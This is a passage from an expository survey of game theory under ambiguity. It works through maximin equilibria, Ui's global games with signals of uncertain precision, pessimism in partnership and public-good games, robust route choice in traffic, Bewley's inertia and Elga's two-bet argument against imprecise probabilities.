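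The looser definitions allow caution that ordinary game theory rules out. Suppose one player gains from joining whatever the other does. If he were sure that she was rational, he would expect her to join and would join too. But if he gives her joining a weight of only 0.35, and her staying out a weight of zero, he values joining at 3.5 and stays out. His choice is not "rationalisable", meaning that it is not a best reply to any belief on which she is rational, but it is still an equilibrium under Dow and Werlang's definition. They give a similar example, in which players choose maximin actions that are not rationalisable, and prove that an equilibrium exists for any degree of uncertainty. Rothe finds that outside zero-sum games every Nash equilibrium is also an equilibrium in this wider sense, but some equilibria in this sense are not Nash equilibria.

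### Ui's investment project

Players can also all choose the safe action without doubting each other's rationality. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2024) describes a large group of players who each decide whether to invest in a project. Investing pays 2 if the project succeeds and −1 if it fails, and not investing pays 0. The project succeeds only if more than two-thirds of the players invest and the state of the world is good, which has a probability of one half. Without further information, the game has two equilibria in which everyone acts alike. In one, everyone invests and each player expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In the other, nobody invests, because anyone who invested alone would lose 1.

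Now suppose each player receives a private signal, good or bad, which matches the state with probability p. The signals are independent given the state. Nobody knows p, which could be anything from 1/2 (a worthless signal) to 1 (a perfect one). Each player updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule for every possible p and then judges investing by its lowest expected payoff.

Take a player with a bad signal first. If the accuracy is p, the state is bad with probability p. Even if everyone else invests, his expected payoff from investing is

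> 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p.

At p = 1 this equals −1, so he stays out.

A player with a good signal can work out that everyone with a bad signal stays out, so the share of players who invest in the good state is at most p. At p = 1/2, at most half of the players invest, so the project fails even in the good state. His lowest expected payoff from investing is therefore −1, and he stays out too. In the only equilibrium, nobody invests.

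A player with a bad signal fears that signals are perfectly accurate, while a player with a good signal fears that they are worthless. If the players knew p, there would be an equilibrium with some investment at any value of p. At p = 1/2 the signals are uninformative, and the two original equilibria remain. At p = 0.6 everyone can invest, because even a player with a bad signal expects a payoff of 0.2. At p = 0.9 the players with good signals can invest while the others stay out, and the average payoff over all players is 0.85.

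The player with good news stays out because he doesn't know how many other players have received bad news. Doubt about his own signal would not be enough to stop him. If the project needed only a good state, he would expect at least 0.5 from investing, even with a worthless signal.

Even a narrow range of possible accuracies, such as 0.65 to 0.68, is enough to end all investment. The range only has to include one accuracy above 2/3, which stops players with bad signals from investing, and one of 2/3 or less, at which too few players get good signals for the project to succeed. Ui puts the limit for the lower accuracy at about 0.79, but that figure comes from averaging the share of bad signals over both states. The limit is 2/3 when investors are counted only in the good state, the only one in which the project can succeed.

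Each player is right to stay out, given that the others do. An observer who compares these players with a group that knew p was 0.9 would still call the result over-cautious, because each player has given up 0.85 on average.

### Currency attacks and unpaid loans

The investment project belongs to a broader class called global games, in which players try to coordinate after receiving noisy private signals about the state. In Ui's standard version, investing pays θ + l − 1, where θ is the state and l is the share of others who invest, and not investing pays 0. Each player sees θ plus some noise and invests if his signal is above a cutoff. The players do not know the precision of the signals, which is 1 divided by the variance of the noise. If there would be a single equilibrium at each known precision, then

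> cutoff with ambiguous precision = the highest of the cutoffs for each possible precision.

A maximin player invests only if investing is worthwhile under every precision he considers, so the most demanding one sets the cutoff.

Information of unknown quality therefore has a different effect from information that players know to be poor. Suppose their prior for θ has a mean of 0.55 and a precision of 2. If they know that the signals also have a precision of 2, solving Ui's equilibrium condition gives a cutoff of about 0.37. If they know that the precision is only 1, the cutoff falls to about 0.08, because they rely more on a prior that favours investing. If they know only that it lies between 1 and 4, the cutoff rises to about 0.44. The effect on behaviour is modest here. When the true precision is 2, about 54 per cent of players invest if they know only the range, compared with 57 per cent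 if they know the precision.

When the prior is less favourable, with a mean below one half, both kinds of information push players towards the safe action. Several equilibria remain if players know the information is very poor, but only one remains if it is sufficiently ambiguous. Ui also shows that when one action is safe, these cautious equilibria remain even if players can randomise.

The consequences for everyone else depend on which action is safe. A speculator who attacks a currency pays a transaction cost and profits only if enough others attack too, while one who holds back gets zero for certain. Ambiguous information therefore makes a currency crisis less likely. A creditor who refuses to renew a loan receives the collateral whatever the other creditors do, while renewing pays only if enough of them also renew, so in this case ambiguous information makes a crisis more likely.

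The loan is similar to a partnership game with many players. Renewing pays 1 if the borrower's project survives and 0 if it fails, and refusing pays the value of the collateral, λ, which can be set at 0.4. The project survives if the share of creditors who refuse is less than θ. The creditors have no prior information about θ, but each has a noisy signal of it. If they know that its precision is ξ, they refuse when the signal is below

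> k(ξ) = λ + Φ⁻¹(λ)/√ξ,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose the project survives if fewer than 45 per cent of creditors refuse, and the true precision is 1. Creditors who know the precision use a cutoff of about 0.15, so about 38 per cent refuse and the project survives. If they think the precision could be anything from 1 to 25, the cutoff rises to about 0.35, so 46 per cent refuse and the project fails.

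Ambiguity alone causes this failure, since changing a known precision in this model doesn't affect which projects survive. Creditors refuse too readily because each guards against the possibility that a discouraging signal is accurate. Ui concludes that when the collateral is worth less than half of a successful repayment, one way to prevent the crisis is to convince creditors that their information can't be very precise.

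Ui applies the currency model to Thailand, whose central bank hid the loss of its foreign reserves while defending the baht in 1996 and 1997. According to the model, more speculators would have attacked if they had known the true level of reserves, and the baht would have floated well before July 1997. The example illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the secrecy.

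### Partial pessimism

Ui's players consider nothing but the worst case. He expects the effects to be weaker for players with milder ambiguity aversion, though he leaves the details to later work. Eichberger and Kelsey use a formula that can represent milder caution and also optimism. A player with "neo-additive" preferences has a probability π in mind but does not fully trust it. He values an action at

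> V = (1 − δ) × expected payoff under π + δ × [α × worst payoff + (1 − α) × best payoff].

Here δ is the weight he gives to ambiguity, from 0 for full confidence in π to 1 for none. The number α measures his pessimism, from 0 if all the ambiguity weight goes to the best payoff to 1 if it all goes to the worst. Some authors define α the other way round.

Suppose a partnership player thinks that the other player will join with probability 0.7, and his δ is 0.5. If he is fully pessimistic, joining is worth

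> 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5,

so he stays out for 4. If a fifth of the ambiguity weight goes to the best payoff instead, joining is worth

> 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10) = 4.5,

and he joins. He switches when just over a tenth of the ambiguity weight goes to the best payoff. The formula also has an interpretation in terms of belief sets. His range for q runs from 0.35 to 0.85, and he gives weight α to the lowest expected payoff in that range and the rest to the highest.

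Eichberger and Kelsey consider the formula restrictive because it gives extra weight only to the best and the worst outcome. In many decisions the worst outcome is death, but people also worry about losing large amounts of money. Their general results therefore use a wider class of beliefs, in which several good and bad outcomes can receive extra weight.

The calculation took the belief of 0.7 as fixed, but in equilibrium it must match what other players do. Suppose both partnership players have the same δ and α. If each believes that the other will join, joining is worth 10(1 − δα). Both can join in equilibrium only if δα is at most 0.6, so strong pessimism rules this equilibrium out. If each believes that the other will stay out, joining is worth 10δ(1 − α). Both can stay out in equilibrium only if δ(1 − α) is at most 0.4, which strong optimism prevents. With δ = 0.5 and full pessimism,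 both equilibria exist, so players with this much ambiguity can still cooperate if each expects the other to.

They may no longer be able to if people differ. Imagine pairs of strangers from a large population, all fully pessimistic, whose ambiguity weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average is still 0.5. If a share π of the population joins, a player values joining at 10(1 − δ)π, so he joins only if

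> δ ≤ 1 − 0.4/π.

If everyone joins at first, the 40 per cent of players with the highest ambiguity weights would rather stay out, which leaves a share of joiners π = 0.6. At that share, only a third of the population still wants to join, and once π falls to a third, nobody does. The most cautious players leave first, and their absence gives the less cautious ones a reason to leave, so no positive share of joiners can be sustained.

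The collapse depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for staying out were 2 instead of 4, the same process would stop with about 72 per cent of the population still joining.

### Complements, substitutes and public goods

In the partnership game, the actions are strategic complements, meaning that a player gains more from joining when the other is more likely to join, so each player's caution encourages the other's. In games of strategic substitutes, a player gains less from acting when others do more. *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2002) finds that ambiguity has opposite effects in the two kinds of game.

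In games with positive externalities, each player benefits when the others do more. A pessimist gives extra weight to the possibility that the others will do little. If the players' efforts are strategic complements, this reduces his incentive to act, so ambiguity lowers equilibrium effort. If they are strategic substitutes, it makes his own effort more valuable, so equilibrium effort rises. The effects reverse if the externality is negative, because the worst case is then that the others do a lot. Experimenters have since tested the prediction with human players.

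When a tree blocks a road shared by two neighbours, their efforts to clear it are substitutes, because either can do the job alone. Each neighbour gains 10 if the road is cleared and loses 4 by going out to clear it, even if both go. A neighbour who goes out therefore gets 6 for certain, while one who stays at home gets 10 if the other goes and 0 if not. Going out is the safe action, so the same caution that prevents a partnership gets the road cleared here.

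Suppose a share π of people in such situations go out. Without ambiguity, people are indifferent between going out and staying at home when 10π = 6, so 60 per cent go out. Both neighbours stay at home in 16 per cent of cases, and the average payoff is 6. If everyone is fully pessimistic and has an ambiguity weight of 0.25, people value staying at home at only 7.5π. The share who go out rises to 80 per cent, the road stays blocked in 4 per cent of cases, and the average payoff rises to 6.4. With an ambiguity weight above 0.4, everyone goes out, so the road is always clear, but half the work is wasted and the average payoff falls back to 6.

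The people who go out at a weight of 0.25 are over-cautious by the standard of a player who knows π. Someone who knew that 80 per cent of neighbours go would stay at home and expect a payoff of 8. But if everyone knew the odds and acted on them, fewer people would go and the average payoff would fall. This mechanism underlies Eichberger and Kelsey's conclusion that ambiguity may reduce free-riding on public goods.

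Eichberger and Kelsey (2006) show that when actions are complements and externalities are positive, greater pessimism in even one player cannot raise the highest or the lowest equilibrium, and may lower both. Their result for substitutes is narrower and covers only symmetric equilibria of symmetric games. If players differ, one player's caution can allow another to do less, which makes the total effect harder to predict.

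### Drivers who expect the worst

Traffic is an example with a negative externality because each driver on a road slows down the others. *Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty* (Meir and Parkes, 2018) models drivers who know only roughly how much traffic each road usually carries. If the actual traffic on a road is s, a driver believes it could be anything from s/r to s × r, where r is at least 1. He assigns no probabilities within that range and chooses the route with the lowest worst-case cost, so in effect he plans as though every road carried r times its actual traffic.

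Suppose drivers can choose between two roads. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes a number of hours equal to the share of drivers on it, so it takes an hour if everyone uses it and half an hour if half of them do. Drivers who know the traffic all take the narrow road, since it is never slower, and they all spend an hour. If half of them took the wide road, the average would be 45 minutes. Drivers with r = 2 produce this split without intending to, because they think the narrow road might carry twice its actual load and so stop choosing it once half of the drivers are on it.

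More uncertainty than this makes things worse again, because too many drivers avoid the narrow road. The table gives the average for this example. It also gives the price of anarchy (the ratio of the total cost in equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost) for the worst network in which each road's cost rises linearly with its traffic.

| Uncertainty, r | Average time in the example (hours) | Price of anarchy in the worst network |
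|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.81 | between 1.33 and 2 |
| 10 | 0.91 | between 2.78 and 5 |

The best value of r is 2 because drivers with r = 2 behave as though they were paying an ideal toll, which would charge each driver for the delay he causes others. When costs rise linearly with traffic, this toll has the same effect as doubling the part of the cost that depends on traffic. Meir and Parkes caution that nobody can set r, since it describes what drivers believe.

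The drivers' caution is also hard to justify from their evidence. When many people choose independently, total traffic is close to its average, so r should be close to 1. Meir and Parkes reply that people tend to perceive uncertainty about a quantity as proportional to its size, even when it isn't.

When drivers differ in r, the mixture has been proved to do about as well as its worst members would on their own, but only for parallel roads between the same two points. This was first claimed for all networks with straight-line costs, but the claim was withdrawn after other researchers found a counterexample. In two-road networks like the example, drivers who minimise their worst-case regret can tolerate more uncertainty. They reach the best outcome when r is about 3.7, and for large r their price of anarchy grows half as fast.

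### Possible repairs

The simplest way to make a maximin player less cautious is to give some weight to the best case, as Leonid Hurwicz suggested. In the original partnership game, where q lies between 0.3 and 0.9, joining becomes the better choice once the best case has more than a sixth of the weight. In Ui's project, if the best case has more than a third of the weight, there is an equilibrium in which everyone with a good signal invests. Nobody investing is also still an equilibrium, because a lone investor loses 1 however accurate the signals are.

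However, the player's information does not determine the right weight, and optimism that helps in one game can harm players in another. Suppose the neighbours with the blocked road keep their ambiguity weight of 0.25 but put all of it on the best case. Each now hopes the other will go, so only 47 per cent go out. The road stays blocked in 28 per cent of cases, and the average payoff falls from 6.4 to 5.3.

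A second repair is to shrink the belief set. Acar and Meir (2020), in *Distance-Based Equilibria in Normal-Form Games*, let each player consider every combination of the others' strategies within a certain distance of their actual strategies. At a distance of zero, the player has no uncertainty and the equilibria are Nash equilibria. At larger distances, some classes of games have better outcomes than they would without uncertainty, as in the traffic example. An action that is strictly best throughout a belief set remains strictly best in any smaller set within it, but a maximin choice may change. Predicting what a player will do when he becomes slightly less uncertain therefore requires knowing the exact limits of his belief set.

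In Ui's project, the position of the range matters more than its width. A range of accuracies from 0.7 to 1 allows players with good signals to invest, while the narrower range from 0.65 to 0.68 prevents all investment. Smaller belief sets help in this project only if the players have evidence that the accuracy is clearly on one side of 2/3. Shrinking the set without evidence removes the protection the rule was meant to provide.

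Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Compromise, Don't Optimize*, propose a third approach based on regret, which they call loss. In a "perfect compromise equilibrium", each player minimises his maximum loss over his set of beliefs. The concept extends perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the usual solution for games that unfold over time with hidden information, and coincides with it when each player has a single belief.

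Schlag and Zapechelnyuk compare their compromise rule with maximin in a market where two firms set prices and the cheaper firm gets all the customers. Neither firm knows the other's production cost. A maximin firm assumes that its rival will undercut it at any profitable price, so it expects no profit and shuts down. A compromising firm balances that possibility against the loss from charging too little when its rival's costs are high. Suppose demand is 100 − p at price p, and both firms know that costs lie between 20 and 40. Under Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's formula, a firm with a cost of 20 charges about 28.4, so it stays in business and makes a profit on every sale.

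The formula limits the firm's loss, but the limit can still be high. In this example, the firm can lose up to 600 by not knowing its rival's cost, compared with the 1,600 a monopolist with the same cost would earn. If costs lie between 23.75 and 26.25, the maximum loss for the lowest-cost firm is 92, or about 6 per cent of its monopoly profit. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk give about 1 per cent for an equivalent case, but their loss formula leaves out the slope of the demand curve. Their figure is correct for a different market, in which two firms choose quantities and are slightly unsure about demand.

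Compromise equilibrium also assumes that players know each other's strategies. The firms are unsure about costs, but each knows what price its rival would charge at any given cost. In the partnership game, a player who knows the other's strategy faces no ambiguity, so the compromise equilibria are the ordinary equilibria, and the concept gives no way to predict which one will occur.

It is more useful in Ui's project, where players may know each other's strategies but not the accuracy of the signals. Suppose everyone with a good signal invests and everyone with a bad one stays out. A player with a good signal can lose at most 1 by investing, if the accuracy is 2/3 or less, but as much as 2 by staying out, if the signals are perfect. He therefore invests. A player with a bad signal has no reason to invest, so the strategies form an equilibrium.

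This works only if players cannot randomise. If they can, a player with a good signal minimises his maximum loss by investing with probability 2/3 when the others with good signals invest for certain. But if every player with a good signal does this, at most two-thirds of the players invest even when the signals are perfect, and the project always fails.

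## Theory of set-valued rules: why an agent may be unable to choose

Maximin and minimax regret sometimes lead to bad choices, but they always rank the actions, because each rule turns a range of beliefs into one score per action. Bewley's unanimity rule produces no such score, so a player whose beliefs rank two actions differently has no preference between them. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

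### Inertia

A player who cannot rank joining against staying out could do either, so incomplete preferences alone don't keep him at the status quo. Bewley's inertia assumption adds that he leaves the status quo only for an option he prefers. In the partnership game, a player who starts outside therefore joins only if he prefers joining, while one who starts as a partner stays unless he prefers leaving.

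A player who is outside joins only if the lowest q in his range is above 0.4, and a player who is inside leaves only if the highest q in his range is below 0.4.

A range from 0.3 to 0.9 fails both tests, so neither player moves. If the range stays centred on 0.6, the outsider will join only when it extends less than 0.2 to either side. With the original range, the outsider joins only if the safe payoff falls below 3, and the insider leaves only if it rises above 9. A player who maximised expected payoff at q = 0.6 would switch at 6 in both directions. Bewley expects a similar gap between what people will pay for insurance against an event of unknown probability and what they will accept for providing it, although he notes that other theories also predict one.

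Inertia protects the player from what economists call a money pump. Suppose he has joined, and he chooses on a whim whenever he cannot rank his options. Someone offers to release him for a fee of 0.5, which would leave him with a certain 3.5. He cannot rank that against staying in, so he might accept. He might then pay the same person another 0.5 to be readmitted, which would put him back where he started but 1 poorer, and the cycle could repeat. A player with inertia refuses the first offer because he accepts only exchanges that raise his expected payoff under every belief, and no series of those can return him to the start with less money.

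Which option is the status quo depends on how strictly one defines inertia. In Bewley's strictest version, a new option arrives as a complete surprise, and the player compares it with what he had already planned to do. If he has arranged to join next week, joining is his status quo even though he is still outside. A looser version starts from the fact that nobody can plan for everything. A sensible person therefore keeps his plan until he finds an improvement, which saves him from constantly changing his mind. Bewley admits that there is little more to say for this version, because nobody has a precise account of what a rational person with limited foresight would do.

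### Two players who wait for each other

Suppose that both partnership players are outside and each has a range from 0.3 to 0.9 for q, the chance that the other joins. Neither passes the test for joining, which requires the lowest q to be above 0.4. Each therefore receives 4, although each would receive 10 if both joined. When one player stays outside, that gives the other no reason to raise its lowest q.

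If the same two people had started inside, both would have stayed in and received 10. Inertia does better than maximin in this case, since a maximin player with this range would leave a working partnership for the certain 4. Inertia can also preserve a bad arrangement. If one player is inside and the other is outside, the insider gets nothing but has no preference for leaving until he learns that the other player has stayed out.

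A player can break the deadlock by joining in full view of the other. The second player then prefers to join whatever her earlier beliefs were, because joining gives her 10 for certain. The first player must still be willing to go first, which requires his lowest probability that she will notice and follow to be above 0.4. That may be easier to meet than the original condition, because he no longer has to guess what she thinks he will do.

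Two agents can also fail to make a deal when they are uncertain about something other than each other. Suppose two farmers can agree to share their harvests. One grows 3 tonnes in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, and the other grows 1 tonne in a wet year and 3 in a dry one. Each farmer's utility is the natural logarithm of the tonnes he ends up with, so both dislike risk, and both think the chance of a wet year is between 0.2 and 0.8. Sharing equally gives each of them 2 tonnes and a utility of 0.69 in either kind of year. Keeping his own crop gives a farmer an expected utility between 0.22 and 0.88, depending on the chance of a wet year. Neither farmer can rank sharing against keeping his own crop, so neither signs, and the same is true of any other exchange they might propose.

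Maximin farmers would sign, because 0.69 is better than 0.22. If the farmers agreed on a single probability, some exchange would also benefit them both. Bewley concludes more generally that people with incomplete preferences may not insure each other even when their circumstances are very different. He adds that the outcome is efficient by their own preferences, since no exchange is better for both under every belief they hold. An observer could call it wasteful only by a standard that the farmers don't share.

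Sticking to the status quo can also help agents avoid an expensive dispute. Bewley considers a firm and its employees who have the same information and agree on what a fair division would be, but who cannot tell what the firm's prospects are. They may honestly disagree about the fair wage, and each side can gain by exaggerating. Strikes and lockouts discourage exaggeration but are expensive, and Bewley suggests that they become more expensive as the prospects become vaguer. An accepted formula, such as last year's wage plus an adjustment for productivity and the cost of living, lets both sides avoid the argument.

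### Permitted, unranked and best under every belief

Three different conditions can look like the same inability to choose: several actions are permitted because each is best under some belief, no action ranks above the status quo, or no action is a best reply to every belief in the set. All three hold for the partnership player who is outside with a range from 0.3 to 0.9, so they are easy to confuse. If the example is changed slightly, some of them hold and others do not.

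| Player's situation | Actions best under some belief | Ranked above the status quo | Best under every belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside for 4, q from 0.3 to 0.9 | Joining, staying out | Nothing | None |
| In a job that pays 2, could join or take a safe job that pays 4, q from 0.3 to 0.9 | Joining, the safe job | Joining, the safe job | None |
| Outside for 4, q from 0.4 to 0.9 | Joining, staying out | Nothing | Joining |
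| Outside for 4, q from 0.1 to 0.3 | Staying out | Nothing | Staying out |

Joining is worth at least 3, so the player whose job pays 2 prefers either alternative to his job and will leave it. His beliefs don't determine which alternative he chooses, but once he has moved, inertia keeps him there.

The player whose range begins at exactly 0.4 is a borderline case. Joining is a best reply to every belief in his set, but he stays out because Bewley's rule requires joining to be strictly better under all of them, and at q = 0.4 the two options are equally good. The player in the last row also stays out, but this is not a failure of the rule, because he prefers staying out.

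*Strategic cautiousness as an expression of robustness to ambiguity* (Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin, 2020) uses the last column of the table to define rationality. A rational player chooses a strategy that is a best reply to every belief in his set. This is stricter than requiring that no other strategy be better under every belief. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin acknowledge that no such strategy exists for some belief sets, and they then call the player not rational. In the partnership game, there is no such strategy whenever the range for q includes values on both sides of 0.4. Randomising doesn't help, because a mixture of joining and staying out is a best reply only when q is exactly 0.4.

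The strict definition is meant to solve an old puzzle. In the main example, Ann chooses between T and D while Bob chooses between L and R. Ann gets 1 from T if Bob plays L, and 1 from D if he plays R; otherwise she gets nothing. If Ann plays T, Bob gets 1 whatever he does, but if she plays D, he gets 2 from L and nothing from R. Bob can therefore never do better with R than with L, and he may do worse. Ann should give R a probability of zero if she trusts him to see this, but a positive probability if she wants to allow for surprises, so no single belief lets her do both.

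Ann's set of beliefs can include one that gives R a probability of zero and another that gives it 0.1. T is the best reply to both, so she plays T. If the set also included a belief that gave R a probability of 0.6, D would be the best reply to that one, and neither action would be the best reply to every belief, as the definition requires.

Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin call a player "cautious" if at least one of his beliefs gives every possible move by the opponent a positive probability. The term does not imply a preference for safety. A partnership player who is sure that q is 0.9 is cautious in this sense, and he joins. Their theorem links the behaviour of players who are rational and cautious, and who reason about each other on that basis, to the repeated elimination of weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Elimination removes nothing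 in the partnership game, because each action is better than the other for some choice by the partner. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that players with wide belief sets will be unable to choose, and it covers only players whose beliefs meet the definition of "cautious".

### Why equilibrium predicts less

Players may be unable to rank their options even when they know each other's strategies. A firm that wants both high profits and high sales, for example, may be unable to rank two plans when one brings more profit and the other more sales. Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, shows how to find the equilibria of such a game by deriving games from it in which every player has complete preferences. The original game's set of equilibria is the union of the sets of equilibria of certain derived games.

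A change to the partnership game shows how large the union can be. Suppose the partners know each other's strategies, but if both join, their venture succeeds with probability r, which could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. Success pays each of them 10, while failure, or joining alone, pays nothing. Staying out still pays 4.

If both players were certain that r = 0.6, the game would have three equilibria: both join, both stay out, or each joins with probability 2/3, which makes the other indifferent. With the full range for r, both staying out is still an equilibrium, but so is every combination in which each player joins with a probability above 4/9. If she joins that often, joining is worth more than 4 to him at r = 0.9 and at most 3 at r = 0.3. He can't rank his options, so nothing he does is a mistake by his own preferences. The same is true for her.

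An observer who knows the players' payoffs and beliefs can therefore rule out very little. Bewley accepts that this may be a defect, since a theory should explain as much as possible, but he suspects that some decisions really are indeterminate. Inertia narrows the prediction only if the observer also knows where the players started or what they had planned.

Incomplete preferences also make it harder to predict the effect of a change in the game. In an ordinary game of strategic complements, economists can often show that better prospects for one player lead everyone to do more. *Complementarity with incomplete preferences* finds that when preferences are incomplete, the usual conditions guarantee neither this result nor an equilibrium in definite actions, and a further condition called monotone closure is needed. Equilibria in definite actions do exist in the paper's application to games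 with private information and Knightian uncertainty.

### Elga's two bets

Incomplete preferences may also lead a single player to turn down free money. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets on the same proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses 10 dollars if H is true and wins 15 otherwise. Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise. The player knows beforehand that he will be offered A and then, immediately afterwards, B. He cares only about money, and nothing will happen in between to change his opinion of H. If he thinks the probability x of H is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.8, then

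Bet A is worth 15 − 25x, which ranges from 12.5 down to −5. Bet B is worth 25x − 10, which ranges from −7.5 up to 10. Both bets together are worth 5, whatever x is.

A player with a single value of x accepts A if x is below 0.6 and B if x is above 0.4, so he always accepts at least one. The player with a range of values can't rank either bet against refusing it. If he has inertia, he refuses both and gets nothing, although accepting both would have paid him 5 for certain. A maximin player who judges each bet separately also refuses both.

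The same mistake is possible in the partnership game if someone also sells, for 4, a bet that pays 10 when the other player stays out. A player with Bewley's preferences turns down the partnership and then the bet, and keeps his safe payoff of 4. If he had taken both, one of them would have paid 10 whatever the other player did, leaving him with 6 after paying for the bet.

Elga's premise is that no perfectly rational person would refuse both bets, though someone who is nearly sure that H is true may reasonably want only B. He concludes that a perfectly rational person must have a single probability for everything. He says he has no further argument for the premise and can only ask readers to imagine the case vividly. Levi rejects the premise because he thinks a rational person need not evaluate both decisions with the same probability, and that requiring this would make judgements of probability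 too rigid over time.

### Breaking the tie

The most direct fix is to add a rule for choosing when beliefs conflict. A player could use the midpoint of his range, which is 0.45 in Elga's example. Bet A is then worth 3.75 and bet B is worth 1.25, so he accepts both. In the partnership game the midpoint is 0.6, and he joins. This removes paralysis and works just as well when other agents are involved, provided the range still describes what he believes about them.

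Elga objects that such a rule defeats the purpose of having a range. The midpoint player would pay up to 45 dollars for a ticket worth 100 if H is true. But evidence too vague to justify a probability of exactly 45 per cent also seems too vague to justify a price of exactly 45 dollars. The objection matters less to someone who only needs a way to decide and doesn't claim that the evidence determines the price.

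Not every tie-breaker recovers the certain 5. Suppose the player uses security, the secondary criterion that Levi discusses, and picks the permitted option with the highest minimum payoff. Refusing A is permitted, because it is best when x is above 0.6, and its minimum of 0 is better than −5. He refuses A, and then refuses B for the same reason. He has a definite answer both times and still forgoes the sure gain. (Tossing a coin between permitted actions also settles each choice.)

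Elga considers another proposal, on which a player's choice changes his beliefs. When the player refuses bet A, his range narrows to the values that support the refusal, from 0.6 to 0.8. Bet B is then worth at least 5, so he accepts it. Elga replies that choosing is not evidence. If a person could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, putting on the poncho should not make her confident that it will rain. This reply is persuasive about the weather, but when H concerns another agent who is watching, a choice may well change the probability of H. The player should then revise his range because he expects her to react, not to make his next decision easier.

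### Planning the whole sequence

A player can also compare complete plans instead of judging each bet as it arrives. Elga's two bets allow four plans: accept both, only A, only B, or neither. Accepting both is worth 5 under every belief and accepting neither is worth 0, so even Bewley's demanding rule ranks accepting both above accepting neither, which gives the player a reason to act. He may still take only one bet, because the rule doesn't rank either single-bet plan against any other plan.

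The plan works only if he carries it out. Once he has accepted A, adding B changes his expected payoff by 25x − 10, which may be negative, so a player who decides afresh will decline B. If he foresees this at the start, he compares A alone with nothing and declines A too. Bewley notes that in some trivial examples, every plan that respects inertia at each step is worse, under all beliefs, than some other plan. Elga's bets are such an example. Bewley proves that this problem disappears if the payoffs of new options are independent of each other and of everything else, but the two bets depend on the same H. If they depended on unrelated events, accepting both could lose money on average, and refusing both would be defensible.

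Elga uses an imaginary bettor named Sally to argue against the view that plans constrain later choices. In one situation, Sally has refused bet A and is now offered bet B. In another, she has only ever been offered B. She cares only about money, and accepting or refusing B has the same consequences in both situations. Elga concludes that the same choices must be rational for her in both, so an earlier plan can't oblige her to accept B. He thinks a rule against breaking plans would be as arbitrary here as a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of "resolute choice" disagree, because people who keep their plans sometimes satisfy their own desires better than people who don't.

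Sally's case is less damaging to planning than it appears. By the time she considers B, she has refused A and can no longer get the certain 5. B alone could be worth anything from −7.5 to 10. An obligation to accept it would prevent the worst combination but would not give her a sure gain. For that, she has to plan, before she answers the first offer, to take both bets.

### Staying consistent with earlier choices

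A more permissive reply lets the player pick any permitted option as long as all his choices together make sense under at least one belief in his set. Elga adapts his version partly from Brian Weatherson's principle "Caprice". A player who refuses A acts as though x is at least 0.6, so he must accept B. A player who accepts A may accept or refuse B, since accepting both makes sense if x is between 0.4 and 0.6, and accepting only A makes sense if x is below 0.4.

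This makes action permissible without giving the player a reason to act. A partnership player with no side bets on offer may join or stay out, because either choice makes sense under some q, and he can stay out forever without violating the principle. Planning doesn't help, since he has only one decision to plan. The principle constrains him only once someone offers the bet that pays 10 if the other player stays out. By staying out himself, he has acted as though q were at most 0.4, which makes the bet worth at least 6, so the principle requires him to buy it for 4.

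Elga also uses Sally's case against this reply. He argues that if refusing B is reasonable when it is the only bet she is offered, a bet she refused earlier cannot make it unreasonable. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answer that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that a person without single probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga's argument falls short. They disagree about whether past choices that no longer affect what a person will get can still count for or against her present ones.

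### When other agents act between the choices

Elga's example works only if nothing happens between the two offers and the player's acceptance has no influence on H. Elga points out that a bet on the World Series may not meet the second condition if the bettor is playing in it. Both conditions can fail when other agents are involved.

Suppose that someone else may take bet B before the player gets to it. Let s be the chance that B is still available, and assume that this has nothing to do with whether H is true. The plan to accept A, and then B if possible, is worth

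> 15 − 25x + s(25x − 10).

The worst case is x = 0.8, where the plan is worth 10s − 5, so the gain that was certain now depends on what someone else will do. He prefers the plan to doing nothing only if he is sure that s is above one half. If he knows only that s lies between 0.3 and 0.9, the plan could lose 2 on average, and he is again unable to rank it above doing nothing.

The player's position is worse if the seller of B knows whether H is true and withdraws B whenever it would pay off, because he can then never use B to cover his loss on A. He is left with A alone, which could be worth as little as −5. A binding offer of both bets, made before he answers, would restore the sure gain.

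A plan is safer to start when its first step does little harm if the rest can't be carried out. In Bewley's example, a person will earn either 3 or 5 and borrows 2 in advance. He thinks the chance of the low income is between 1/6 and 1/3. Insurance may later become available that pays two units if his income is low for every unit he gives up if it is high. If he hasn't planned for the insurance, he declines it, because it isn't worth buying when the chance of a low income is 1/6. Had he planned for it, he could have borrowed slightly more and used the insurance to cover the extra debt if his income turned out to be low. Bewley calculates that, if the extra loan is small enough, this is better under every belief in his range, however unlikely the insurance is to appear. Borrowing a little extra costs him almost nothing even if the insurance is never offered, whereas Elga's player who accepts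 A and then loses the chance to take B may be left with a bad bet.

The consistency principle doesn't depend on what comes later, so the player can still apply it when others intervene. It needs one adjustment if he learns something about H from their actions. Suppose he refuses A and then learns that H is much less likely than he thought. He may now refuse B too and end up with nothing, without contradicting himself, because a single starting belief, revised after the news, can justify both refusals.

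## Theory of learning: why uncertainty about other agents may never shrink

The calculations so far took the player's range for q as fixed. A player who meets many possible partners can instead count how many of them join and revise his range. Once the whole range lies above or below 0.4, maximin, minimax regret and Bewley's rule all give the same definite answer. Whether this ever happens depends on what he can observe, how the other agents choose and which beliefs he starts with.

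### When counting is enough

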